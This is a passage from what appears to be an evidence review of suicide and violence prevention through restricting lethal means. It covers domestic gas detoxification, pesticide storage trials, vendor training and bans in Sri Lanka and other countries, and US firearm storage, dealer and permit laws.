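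| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −4.1 |

In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose by about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, and in Belgium by almost ten times as much. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, that would not account for most of the increase, so Clarke and Mayhew were right that suicide was rising for other reasons. Some people may also have switched. Where gas had been a small part of the total, as in Belgium, the change in the gas supply could hardly have shown up in the national rate, whether or not people switched.

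Scotland fits Clarke and Mayhew's argument less well. Suicides by other methods rose there by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, so displacement alone could explain the rise. Crombie, in *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, traced the gap between the two countries to smaller improvements among Scots over 45, not to differences in gas suicide. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, re-examined several of these countries using regression and found evidence of displacement in the Netherlands but none in Scotland, Northern Ireland or Switzerland. So some people probably switched methods in the Netherlands, where the total rose, but this may not have happened in Scotland, even though its figures in the table look worse for Clarke and Mayhew.

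The other causes are less clear. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found that British suicides by means other than gas rose and fell with unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980. Two series that both rise over 25 years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, and the correlation was 0.70 in the shorter period from 1964 to 1974. Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and largely indirect. Lim and colleagues point out that other lethal products were also becoming more common in homes in those years. This complicates the dispute, because the people who use a new product can include some who would otherwise have used gas and some who would not otherwise have attempted suicide.

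### How the two reviews read the same figures

Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable data on gas, counting England and Wales separately. Suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. Steeg and colleagues took this as evidence of some method substitution. Lim and colleagues considered all the poisons together and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental.

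Their main test plotted 29 measures, comparing the change in suicides by the restricted poison with the change in suicides by other methods. They say complete displacement would give a slope of −1, and they found −0.06 (confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). However, the equation printed with the graph treats the change in other methods as the explanatory variable. Unrelated swings in other methods, which are common in the table above, therefore pull the slope towards zero. Even complete displacement would then give a slope between −1 and zero, so a result near zero is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks.

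The test also pools gas with pesticides and medicines. Lim and colleagues noticed that increases in other methods were concentrated among the gas conversions and in the years 1960 to 1975, a pattern that pooling dilutes. Steeg's reading therefore seems better for gas, provided it is limited to some substitution, since the English and Welsh counts rule out full substitution.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

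All these figures compare a country with its own past, so they cannot show how many people would have died if the gas had stayed poisonous. Any estimate of that number depends heavily on the assumed trend. Wells estimated that the falling rate saved about 6,700 lives between 1963 and 1970, but he took 1963, the worst year in the series, as the reference year. Measured against the average number of deaths in 1958–61, the saving over the same years is roughly 3,100.

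The error can also make a measure look more effective than it was, as it probably did in the first study of Dublin's coal ban. Swiss suicides fell by 4.1 per 100,000 while gas suicides fell by only 1.9, so more than half of the decline was not due to people losing access to toxic gas.

A stronger design would compare places that changed their gas at different times, as Fukushima and colleagues did with smoke control areas. Lester tried this with English cities and found no significant effect, but it was a weak test because the sample was small and the cities with less toxic gas still had high levels of carbon monoxide at the end of the study. Statistical methods that project the earlier trend forward would also help. Only four of Lim's 62 studies used one, and all four were about medicines.

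The year-by-year record for England and Wales partly makes up for this. Deaths fell along with the carbon monoxide in the gas for more than a decade, and any other explanation would have to match that timing and affect almost only gas suicides. National totals also don't show who was saved. Kreitman found signs that suicides by other methods had offset the fall in gas suicides in some age and sex groups, so the average benefit may hide groups that gained very little.

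## Pesticides: locked storage, buyer licences and product bans

British householders only had to let the fitters in for their gas to be made safer, whereas farmers buy, store and spray pesticides themselves. Pesticides are a common means of suicide in much of rural Asia. They account for between 110,000 and 168,000 suicides a year worldwide, about a fifth of the total, according to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024). In Sri Lanka, governments and researchers have tried to reduce these deaths through measures on farms, in shops and at the port.

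### Small farms and their stores

Nearly a third of employed Sri Lankans work in agriculture. In one irrigated district of the North Central Province, 79% of households farmed or had used or stored pesticides in the previous season. There are far fewer sellers. *Gatekeeper training for vendors to reduce pesticide self-poisoning in rural South Asia* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) reports about 670 shops for some 2.7 million people, or roughly one for every 4,000. The shops depend on importers, and a 1980 Act lets the government decide which pesticides importers may bring in.

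Mohamed, Manuweera and colleagues (2009), in *Pattern of pesticide storage before pesticide self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka*, interviewed 669 people admitted to a district hospital after pesticide self-poisoning. In 76% of cases the pesticide had been in or just outside the home, and in 10% in a field. The other 14% had bought it in the few hours before the poisoning.

Only eight of the 511 products kept at home had been locked up. Whether this is a strong case for locks depends on how many households locked up their pesticides. If only 2% did, about eight would be expected even if locks made no difference.

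Locking pesticides away takes time and attention. Farmers have to unlock and relock the box each time they buy or spray pesticides, which probably takes only minutes but continues for as long as the family keeps farming. Someone also has to keep the key hidden and replace the lock when it breaks. Using a shared village store takes more effort, because farmers must walk there from their fields and some schemes require a second person to open the locker.

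Boxes can also bring pesticides closer to the household. *A community-based cluster randomised trial of safe storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Konradsen and colleagues, 2011) describes pilot projects in which farmers who had kept pesticides in the fields moved them to the house once they had a box. In one pilot, 82% of the boxes were securely locked after seven months but only 55% after two years.

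### The storage trial

These doubts led to a large experiment, which Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) report in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*. The researchers randomly chose 90 villages to receive boxes and 90 to carry on as before. The villages had 53,382 participating households with about 224,000 people, and they followed each group of villages for three years.

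After four years of pilots, the trial team chose a weatherproof plastic box that families could sink into the ground outside the house. The team gave out 20,457 boxes, enough for 95% of the eligible households, and checked two weeks later that people had installed them. After that, it mostly left households alone, apart from posters and a reminder at farmers' meetings every six months, because a national scheme could hardly do more. Other staff, who did not know which villages had boxes, collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners.

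In five villages the researchers visited to study use of the box, 72% of households said they were using it after one year and 76% after two. At the end of the third year, a survey of about a quarter of all households found that 53% in the box villages locked pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% in the comparison villages.

The apparent drop from 76% to 53% arose partly because the survey included households that had never qualified for a box, about a fifth of the total. Among households that were storing pesticides at the time, 87% in the box villages said they locked them up at least sometimes, compared with about 10% in the comparison villages. Even if some households exaggerated, the boxes changed behaviour a good deal.

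The boxes did not clearly change the number of poisonings. Among people aged 14 and over, there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the box villages and 641 in the comparison villages. The adjusted rate was 7% lower with boxes (rate ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08), a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a reduction of one-third. The interval makes a reduction much above one-fifth unlikely, but it is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. There were 82 deaths from self-harm by all methods in the box villages and 67 in the others, a difference that is also within the range of chance.

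Pearson and colleagues attribute the result to the demands of safe storage, which needs persistent effort from every family for life. Reminders might sustain that effort, but a public programme could not afford them. They add that a lack of reminders was probably not decisive, because the boxes did no better in the first year than in the third.

An editorial in an environmental health journal said that such schemes had failed largely because nobody had taught farmers why locking mattered. Eddleston (2018), a co-author of the trial, objected in *Response to Jors et al, Environmental Health Insights* that staff had explained this when they handed over the boxes, at the two-week check and in later reminders. There was no sign of a benefit even in the first months, when use of the boxes would have been highest.

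Who has the key may matter more than whether people comply with locked storage. A lock mainly stops people without a key, but in the hospital survey 40% of the patients were full-time farmers and nearly half had bought the product themselves. If many of these patients could open the lock, better compliance would not help much.

The trial did not strictly test a rule on users, since the boxes were free and nobody faced a fine for leaving one open. A legal duty to lock pesticides away would give households another reason to do so. But most of those storing pesticides already said they locked them up at least some of the time, and an inspector would have trouble catching the times they didn't.

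### Licences to buy

A buyer's licence controls pesticides at the point of sale. Farmers must show that they need the product for their work, and shops must refuse everyone else. The evidence on these licences comes from three European countries, all included in the tables compiled by Lim and colleagues.

Finland required a licence for the insecticide parathion from 1960. Suicides involving it fell from 1.71 per 100,000 people in 1959 to 0.32 in 1973. Suicides by other methods did not change in the first few years, although the national total was higher by 1973.

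Britain required a licence to buy concentrated paraquat, a weedkiller, from 1972. Paraquat suicides there rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a licence in 1975, and its paraquat suicides rose from seven in 1974 to 13 in 1976.

These figures do not show that the British licence made things worse. Thirty deaths among about 55 million people is a rate of about 0.05 per 100,000, roughly a thirtieth of Finland's rate before its licence, and numbers that small can double for many reasons. Paraquat had also been on the market only since the early 1960s, so its use was probably still spreading.

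Finland restricted a product that already accounted for about one suicide in twelve, so there was much more to prevent. In all three countries, licence holders still kept the product in their sheds, where their families could reach it.

### Asking shopkeepers to screen buyers

Sri Lanka already licenses pesticide sellers. They have to take a one-day course and pass a written examination, though in one group of 28 sellers, half had never taken the course. The course covers labelling, storage and toxicity, but not how to recognise a customer in distress.

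Researchers considered several ways of checking buyers, including identity cards for farmers, prescriptions and waiting periods. Local officials, farmers and shopkeepers preferred training for sellers, partly because farmers expected it not to affect them. An earlier comparison of customers had found that 72% of those who bought pesticides for self-harm were drunk, not farmers, or both, which a shopkeeper might notice.

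Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues (2018), in *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*, tested a two-hour course for 28 sellers in 14 shops. In the three months before the course, three sellers had turned away a customer they suspected of planning self-poisoning. In the three months after it, 15 of the 25 sellers the researchers could reach again had done so, refusing 21 people in all. Sellers heard from their communities that they had prevented at least seven suicide attempts. They also learned of four customers in town shops whose intentions they had missed. Village sellers knew most of their customers personally, but town sellers did not.

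The pilot had no comparison shops, and its results are the sellers' own reports. It also did not measure how many of the 21 refused customers wanted the product for a crop, although turning away legitimate buyers is the usual drawback of making gatekeepers more cautious.

Screening can only stop people who buy pesticides shortly before a suicide attempt. Weerasinghe and colleagues estimate that they account for 15–20% of attempts involving pesticides and 30–50% of deaths. If sellers turned away every customer who was drunk or not a farmer, and none of those customers went elsewhere, screening would prevent 72% of these attempts, or 11–14% of all pesticide attempts. If the same 72% applies to deaths, screening would prevent perhaps a fifth to a third of them.

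A full trial, which began in 2019, covers 70 administrative divisions. Sellers are trained area by area in random order, so the areas still waiting serve as the comparison for those already trained. The researchers had to add a second region after the first six months because pesticide poisonings were running at about half the expected rate. The trial should have finished at the end of 2022. Its registry entry, SLCTR's *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), lists no results, but the team last updated it in January 2022.

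### Sri Lanka's bans

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the early 1990s. Its government withdrew two of the most toxic insecticides in 1984, and by 1995 it had removed all pesticides in class I, the World Health Organization's category for the most acutely toxic. It banned another insecticide in 1998. Between 2008 and 2011 it phased out paraquat and two insecticides. These three products together accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths from pesticide poisoning in one large hospital study.

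The last phase-out was the simplest form of point-of-supply control. The authorities cut each product's import quota by one-third a year until it reached zero, which gave farmers three years to find replacements. An earlier ban on the two insecticides in a single province had reduced hospital admissions, but the proportion of patients who died fell only temporarily.

*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) follows the results in police records. Self-poisoning killed 42 people per 100,000 a year in 1994–96, or 79% of all suicides. By 2010–12 it killed 11 per 100,000, or 48%. Those percentages imply that the combined rate for all other methods rose only from about 11 to about 12. One of those methods had become more common, especially among the young, while others had become rarer. Even if the bans caused the whole net increase, it offset only about 3% of the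 fall in self-poisoning deaths.

The bans may not explain the whole decline in suicide. Suicide among Sri Lankans aged 17 to 25 had been falling since the early 1980s, well before the main ban in 1995, and there was no unaffected region for comparison. But the decline in the older age groups began around the time of that ban, and an earlier analysis found that unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not explain it.

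Hospital records help to explain how the bans worked. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning of all kinds rose from 328 to 463 per 100,000 among men and from 270 to 421 among women, but the patients admitted became less likely to die.

Noghrehchi and colleagues followed 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals from 2002 to 2019. Among those who had taken a pesticide, the death rate fell from 10.9% before the 2008–11 phase-out to 3.9% afterwards. The share of cases involving pesticides also fell, from 45.5% to 27.5%, as people took other substances that were much less often fatal.

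Many people in Sri Lanka therefore did switch, and displacement was large when measured by attempts. But switching offset very few of the avoided deaths, so *d* was small. Much of the benefit came from the replacement usually being less dangerous, unlike the detergent buyers' substitutes.

Estimates of lives saved vary with the starting point. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate of 93,000 lives saved since 1995, mostly through pesticide regulation. A count from 1995, when the suicide rate was near its peak, probably includes some decline that would have happened anyway. Lim and colleagues cite a narrower comparison, with 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years.

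### Bans in other countries

Lim and colleagues could calculate their before-and-after ratios for seven pesticide measures, this time over about five years. A ratio below 1 means a fall.

| Country and measure | Pesticide suicides | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, licence, 1960 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Germany, withdrawal, about 1984 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Sri Lanka, bans, 2008–11 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| South Korea, ban, 2011–12 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
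| Inner Mongolia (China), bans, 2011–12 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Bangladesh, bans, 2000 | 0.69 | not reported |
| Crete (Greece), withdrawal, 2003 | 0.86 | 1.01 |

Only Crete showed no clear fall, and its numbers were too small to reveal one. Suicides by other methods did not clearly rise anywhere in the table. This pattern is much more consistent than the one for domestic gas.

The biggest proportional fall in pesticide suicides followed Finland's licence. Lim and colleagues conclude that these suicides fell more often after bans than after licences. This is true of the studies they collected, but those studies covered only three licences, two of which concerned a handful of deaths a year.

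Steeg and colleagues examined nine reviews of pesticide restrictions and also concluded that bans are the most effective kind. One of the nine reviews covered measures short of a ban. Only one of its five studies was large enough to detect an effect, and it found none. Apart from the storage trial, there is therefore little evidence against weaker measures.

The best-rated of the nine is Rubbo and colleagues' *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (2025), which covers nine studies from six Asian countries published since 2017. The six studies that allowed for the trend before the ban found that pesticide suicides fell by between 28% and 60.5%. Only five studies looked at suicides by all methods, and four of them reported a fall. Five of the nine studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

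Total suicides did not fall everywhere. In Taiwan, which withdrew 36 formulations in the 1980s and 1990s, pesticide suicides fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 2010, while the overall suicide rate rose from 18.8 to 21.3 per 100,000. In India, pesticide suicides roughly halved between 2001 and 2014, but suicides by another method rose so quickly that the total probably did not fall.

### South Korea after twelve years

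South Korea banned paraquat mainly because European regulators had done so and because of concern about Parkinson's disease, not to prevent suicide. It stopped new sales in November 2011 and completed the ban in October 2012. It also withdrew several highly toxic insecticides at about the same time.

Between 2011 and 2013, pesticide suicides fell from 5.26 to 2.67 per 100,000 people, and all suicides fell from 34.9 to 30.26. Pesticide suicides account for 2.6 of the fall of 4.6 in the overall rate, so more than two-fifths of it came from methods the ban did not cover.

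*Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to the end of 2023. Pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month before the ban and 81 a month after it. Because the number was already falling before the ban, Kim and colleagues compared the later figures with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimate that the ban prevented 10,846 pesticide suicides, 48% of the number expected without it.

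The confidence interval runs from −567 to 29,715, so it narrowly includes zero. Fitting the model only to the years before the ban gave an estimate of 11,473, with an interval entirely above zero (793 to 26,700). The decline steepened in the first three years, as had been expected if farms and shops were using up old stock, and did not steepen further after that.

The total number of suicides hardly changed, averaging 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it. Pesticide suicides fell by 163 a month, while suicides by other methods rose by 164. On these averages alone, everyone who would have used pesticide could have switched to another method.

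Kim and colleagues think it was not. They found that one method that became much more common in these years began its rise in August 2008, more than three years before the ban, and involved people of different ages and a different mix of men and women. The ban is therefore unlikely to have started the rise, but some people may still have switched later, to that method or another. As with Dutch gas, the ban could have prevented suicides even though the total stayed flat, if other causes were pushing suicide up. Both series fell together in the early Korean figures, which made the ban look more clearly successful than the longer record does.

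### Farm output, cost and industry objections

Studies so far have found little sign that banning useful pesticides costs farmers money, though dearer substitutes or lost crops might be expected. In *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018) examined deaths and farm production after the ban of 2000. Pesticide suicides fell by 65% between 1996 and 2014, and the death rate from all unnatural causes fell by a quarter. The ban did not hamper farm output, and total pesticide use rose, so farmers evidently found other products. In *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India*, Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues (2020) state that bans in several South Asian countries reduced suicide without affecting output, and Pearson and colleagues report little if any effect on yields in Sri Lanka.

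Much of this work comes from overlapping teams, and Eddleston is an author of several of the papers. National harvests also depend on rainfall, seed and fertiliser. A national average could easily hide a small loss on certain crops or higher costs for poorer farmers.

If farm losses are small, bans must cost little for each life saved, since the remaining cost is mostly paperwork and border checks. *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people* cites a World Health Organization study which concluded that national bans can be cost-effective in countries where pesticides account for many suicides. Bans are less cost-effective where pesticides account for few suicides, as in Britain in the 1970s, because they cost the same but prevent fewer deaths.

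Manufacturers have long preferred locked storage, which, unlike a ban, does not reduce sales. According to the storage trial's 2011 protocol, the industry argued for secure boxes, ran its own projects to test and spread them, and supported meetings about them in Singapore, Durban and Geneva. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention also promoted safer storage, so support for the idea was not purely commercial.

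From 2004, companies also tested versions of paraquat in Sri Lanka that were meant to be less dangerous if swallowed. Pearson and colleagues describe the benefit of this kind of change as modest. The government banned paraquat a few years later.

Eddleston objects to the industry's assumption that misuse is at fault rather than the product, and regards self-poisoning as an occupational hazard because the pesticide would not be in the house if the family did not farm with it. Eddleston also criticises the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in dangerous chemicals, for disregarding these deaths because governments blame them on the person, and thinks that faith in safe storage delayed prevention by several years.

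The treaty's members added two more insecticides to its list in 2025. Listing doesn't ban a product, but exporters may then ship it only if the importing country has agreed to accept it.

### Restrictions that went wrong

Sri Lanka restricted four more pesticides between 2013 and 2016, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. All four were much less toxic than those it had already withdrawn. Pesticides' share of self-poisoning cases did not change, but the proportion of pesticide patients who died was roughly double what the earlier trend implied (confidence interval 1.39 to 2.83 times). Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that more toxic products replaced the restricted ones.

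Several hospitals had stopped supplying data by then, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the explanation is right, though, *d* is above one here. Noghrehchi and colleagues advise regulators to withdraw every pesticide that kills more than 5% of those who take it, and not to ban less lethal ones while more dangerous products remain on sale.

A far broader restriction followed in spring 2021, when President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government stopped imports of synthetic fertiliser as well as pesticides. It presented this as a move to organic farming, while the country was also running short of foreign currency. Farmers had a few months to change methods they had used for decades, and there was far too little organic fertiliser to meet their needs.

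The government lifted the ban in November 2021, when planting for the main rice harvest was already under way. That harvest, in early 2022, was more than a third smaller than the previous year's, and the country, which had grown nearly all its own rice, had to import it.

Most of the loss probably came from the missing fertiliser, so the 2021 import ban is poor evidence against banning particular pesticides. The ban did stop the goods from arriving, but farmers had no substitute, and almost every farm in the country bore the cost of the precaution within a single season. The phase-out of 2008–11, by contrast, removed three products over three years from a market of more than 200, and farmers could spray something else.

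## Firearms: storage laws, licensed sellers and home-made guns

Bans on pesticides work fairly quickly because farmers use up what they have and must then buy something else, but guns last for decades. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned 393 million guns in 2017, and Americans have since bought roughly 15 million new ones a year. Even if every seller obeyed a new sales rule from tomorrow, about three-quarters of the guns in private hands ten years from now would predate it.

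This stock problem is less serious for street crime than for gun deaths at home. Nearly half of the crime guns that federal agents traced between 2017 and 2021 had left the shop less than three years earlier, so a rule on sales can affect crime within a few years. Such a rule does nothing about guns already kept at home, and more than half of American gun deaths are suicides. Household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, according to RAND (2026), a research organisation that has spent ten years reviewing studies of gun laws. But Alaska and Colorado have much higher suicide rates than states with similar gun ownership.

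The number of guns already in private hands also affects what the law can ban. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects guns "in common use" for lawful purposes such as self-defence. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used that test to strike down New Jersey's ban on semi-automatic rifles. Americans own more than 32 million rifles of the kind such bans cover, according to an industry figure cited in Reason's *New Jersey's Bans on Commonly Owned Rifles and Magazines Are Unconstitutional* (2026). A legislature that waits until a gun is popular may therefore be too late to ban it. The Supreme Court has taken up a similar case from Illinois.

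### Storage laws and how breaches come to light

Since most guns are already in people's homes, many states regulate how owners keep them. Florida passed the first child-access prevention law in 1989. These laws penalise an adult who leaves a gun where a minor can get it, and broader safe-storage laws require owners to lock up their guns even if no children are around. By January 2020, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had some form of child-access law, according to The Trace (2020). In some states an owner commits an offence only if a child gets the gun, but Massachusetts, one of the strictest, can charge an owner if a child could have got it.

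Police cannot enter homes to check for unlocked guns, so they usually learn of a breach when a child has shot someone or taken a gun to school. Suppose a child has a one in 10,000 chance each year of getting hold of a particular unlocked gun. Even if a $5,000 fine always followed, the expected penalty would be 50 cents a year, which is unlikely to sway parents who are not already worried about the injury itself. If storage laws work, they probably do so by telling owners about the danger and changing what they regard as normal.

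In a 2023 national survey of 2,264 gun owners, nearly a third said they kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) compared owners in states with and without child-access laws. After adjusting for other differences, it found safer storage only in the states with the strictest laws. The laws were linked to safer storage only in the least socially disadvantaged group of counties.

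Giving people somewhere to lock their guns changes storage more reliably. Federal law already makes dealers supply a lock or other safety device with every handgun they sell, but the device only helps if the buyer uses it. Grossman and colleagues tested a more convenient option, gun cabinets, in a randomised trial in six Alaska Native villages, published in 2012. A year after the cabinets were installed, 35% of the homes that had them reported an unlocked gun, compared with 89% of the homes still waiting for one. The trial covered only 255 homes, far too few to show whether cabinets prevent deaths. Sri Lanka's pesticide trial needed about 224,000 people to test that kind of effect.

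### The evidence on deaths

*Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how gun deaths changed after each kind of state law, using laws that changed between 1970 and 2016. Child-access laws had the most favourable result, a 6% fall in firearm deaths associated with the laws and a 97% probability that the true effect was a reduction, according to RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020).

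In a state with 1,000 gun deaths a year, a 6% fall would mean 60 fewer. The total can change by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so effects of this size are hard to detect. A later analysis of six kinds of law, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, again found that child-access laws were the most likely to reduce deaths, and that the effects of individual laws were generally small and very uncertain.

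RAND's latest review covers 207 studies. The table gives some of its ratings, as summarised in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

| Law | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access prevention | Supportive | Fewer firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among the young |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Supportive | Fewer firearm suicides among the young |
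| Waiting period | Moderate | Fewer firearm suicides and total homicides |
| Background checks by dealers | Moderate | Fewer firearm homicides |
| Background checks on private sales | Moderate | Fewer total homicides |
| Permit to purchase | Limited | Fewer firearm and total homicides |

RAND gives its top rating, "supportive," when at least three studies using at least two independent data sets point the same way, or when a rigorous experiment shows the effect. The ratings rank evidence within gun research, so even a supportive rating does not mean that the evidence is as good as the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

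Gun-rights groups have both used RAND's findings selectively and attacked them. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA, 2018) cited RAND's review as evidence that dealer checks work, and stressed its inconclusive results for the most popular gun-control proposals. Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, dismisses the whole series because a foundation set up by supporters of gun control funds it. The funding is a reason to check RAND's work, but it doesn't show that any particular rating is wrong.

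The survey results are a stronger reason for doubt. If most child-access laws barely change how people store guns, it is unclear how they reduce deaths. The strictest laws may account for most of the benefit, or the survey may be too small to detect a modest change in behaviour. States that passed these laws may also have been getting safer for other reasons, which the statistical models only partly control for.

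Locks should protect children better than they protected Sri Lankan farmers, because a child usually has no key. Storage laws protect adult owners much less, because they have the key. Steeg and colleagues' review of reviews, which also covered firearms, found that restrictions may reduce suicide, but that the effects are small and the studies weak.

### Owners who want a gun within reach

Many owners keep a gun unlocked on purpose. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of gun owners said protection was a major reason for owning one. Someone who hears a window break at night may have only seconds to find a key or remember a code in the dark. For such an owner, the burden of a lock is the risk of being too slow, and a cheap lock does not remove it.

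The Supreme Court partly accepted this argument in *Heller*, holding that Washington, D.C.'s requirement to keep guns at home dismantled or locked made self-defence impossible. But in 2014 another federal appeals court upheld a San Francisco law that required residents to lock up handguns they were not carrying. It reasoned that owners could keep a gun on them at home and open a modern safe quickly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has told lower courts to judge gun laws by historical tradition, which reopens the question of whether storage laws are constitutional.

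Nobody knows how many people have been unable to defend themselves because their gun was locked up. RAND describes the effect on defensive gun use as one of the main objections to child-access laws and says nobody has evaluated it rigorously. Estimates of how often Americans use guns in self-defence range from under 100,000 times a year in the government's survey of crime victims to more than two million in some telephone surveys. A law that applies only where children could reach a gun limits any such effect, because owners with no children around can still decide how to store their guns.

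### Licensed dealers

The main federal controls apply to sellers. Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968 after finding that criminals were evading state laws by ordering guns through the mail. Businesses that make, import or deal in guns need a federal licence. They must keep sales records, and makers and importers must put a serial number on every gun. Since the 1990s, dealers have also had to check private buyers against records of people whom the law bars from owning guns, and turn away those who fail this simple test.

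Buyers can legally avoid licensed dealers. Federal law does not require an owner who occasionally sells a gun to hold a licence or run a background check, though some states require the check. In a 2016 government survey of prisoners who had had a gun during their offence, 43% had got it on the street or from the underground market, and only about 10% from a shop or other retail source. Gun-rights groups conclude that checks mostly inconvenience honest people. Supporters of checks reply that dealers first sold nearly all these guns, and that the figures are a reason to require checks on private sales too.

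In 2024 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses dealers, widened its definition of who is in the business of selling guns. A Texas court struck the rule down in June 2026, and the ATF has proposed a narrower one. Gun Owners of America still objects, arguing that under the new proposal the agency could treat ordinary behaviour, such as keeping a list of one's guns or reselling a gun soon after buying it, as evidence of unlicensed dealing (AmmoLand, *GOA Warns ATF’s Gun Dealer Rule Rollback Still Leaves Gun Owners Exposed*, 2026).

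The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) makes fewer than 10,000 inspections a year, for roughly 130,000 licences. The Trump administration ended a policy of revoking licences over certain paperwork errors, and in spring 2026 it published 34 rule changes. Tuccille welcomes the changes as modest relief from red tape (*ATF Rule Changes Could Ease Restrictions for Gun Owners and Dealers*, 2026). The president of Brady, a gun-control group, argues that the government cannot be tough on crime while loosening such rules (NPR, *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration*, 2026). Another proposal would let sellers ship guns directly to buyers' homes (Miller, *Guns could be shipped directly to homes under major rule change*, 2026). An agency cannot remove the background check itself, because the statute requires it.

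### Permits to purchase

About a dozen states also require a permit to buy a handgun. Applicants usually deal directly with the police, often give fingerprints and in some states take a course. These requirements make it harder to buy with false papers or through a friend with a clean record, and the delay may matter to someone buying in anger.

Most of the evidence comes from Connecticut, which introduced a permit law in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed one in 2007. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere compared each state with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its homicide rate before the change. In the first such study of Connecticut, from 2015, firearm homicides over ten years were 40% lower than in the synthetic state. A 2020 study by McCourt and colleagues extended the data to 2017.

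| State and change | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, permit law introduced | −28% | −23% to −41% |
| Missouri, permit law repealed | +47% | +24% |

These effects are large, and opposite changes in the law produced opposite results. McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which required checks at the point of sale without a permit, and found no consistent effect on deaths. If that is right, requiring a permit matters more than requiring a check.

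But homicides without a gun also rose by 18% in Missouri, and a gun law is unlikely to have caused that rise. Something else was probably making the state more violent, and it likely accounts for some of the 47%. The estimate for Connecticut depends heavily on the choice of comparison states, and in the 2015 study most of the weight fell on one small state, Rhode Island. RAND rates the evidence on permits as only "limited", although it is more confident in that evidence than before.

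### The dealers behind traced guns

When police recover a gun at a crime scene, they can ask the ATF to trace it by its serial number from the maker to the dealer and then to the first buyer. In 1998, 1.2% of dealers, about 1,000 of 83,000, had sold 57% of the guns traced to dealers still in business, and most dealers had sold none of them. Enforcement would cost little if regulators could concentrate on those 1,000 dealers.

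A dealer can appear often in police gun traces without doing anything wrong. Suppose police eventually trace one gun in every 200, whoever sold it. A shop that sells 4,000 guns a year will have 20 traces for each year's sales, while a shop that sells 40 will have one for every five years' sales. A shop in a violent city will also have more traces than an equally careful shop in farming country. Guns sold by a careful dealer may be traced because a buyer lied convincingly or a thief stole them from their lawful owner. Police also choose which guns to trace, and some traced guns were never used in a crime. A fair comparison would divide traces by sales and allow for location, but Congress has restricted the release of trace data since 2003.

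One shop's sales practices can still affect how many guns reach criminals. In 1999 a Milwaukee dealer stopped selling small, cheap handguns. It had sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from criminals soon after sale. Webster and colleagues found that the number of such guns from that shop then fell by 73%, and the number from all dealers by 44%. Those figures suggest that few of its customers went to another shop. The evidence comes from one dealer in one city, under pressure from publicity and lawsuits, and the count leaves out older guns bought second-hand.

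Legal liability might push other dealers the same way, but in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Supporters argue that a firm that sells a lawful product lawfully should not be liable for a stranger's crime. Critics say the law protects the few careless dealers along with the rest.

### Australia's buyback

Australia went further and reduced the number of privately owned guns. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register every gun, and require each owner to have a licence, secure storage and a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, which did not include self-defence. Over the following year the government bought back about 650,000 newly banned guns, roughly a fifth of the country's guns.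 Because owners need a licence, the police know where the guns are and can inspect how people store them, which American police generally cannot do.

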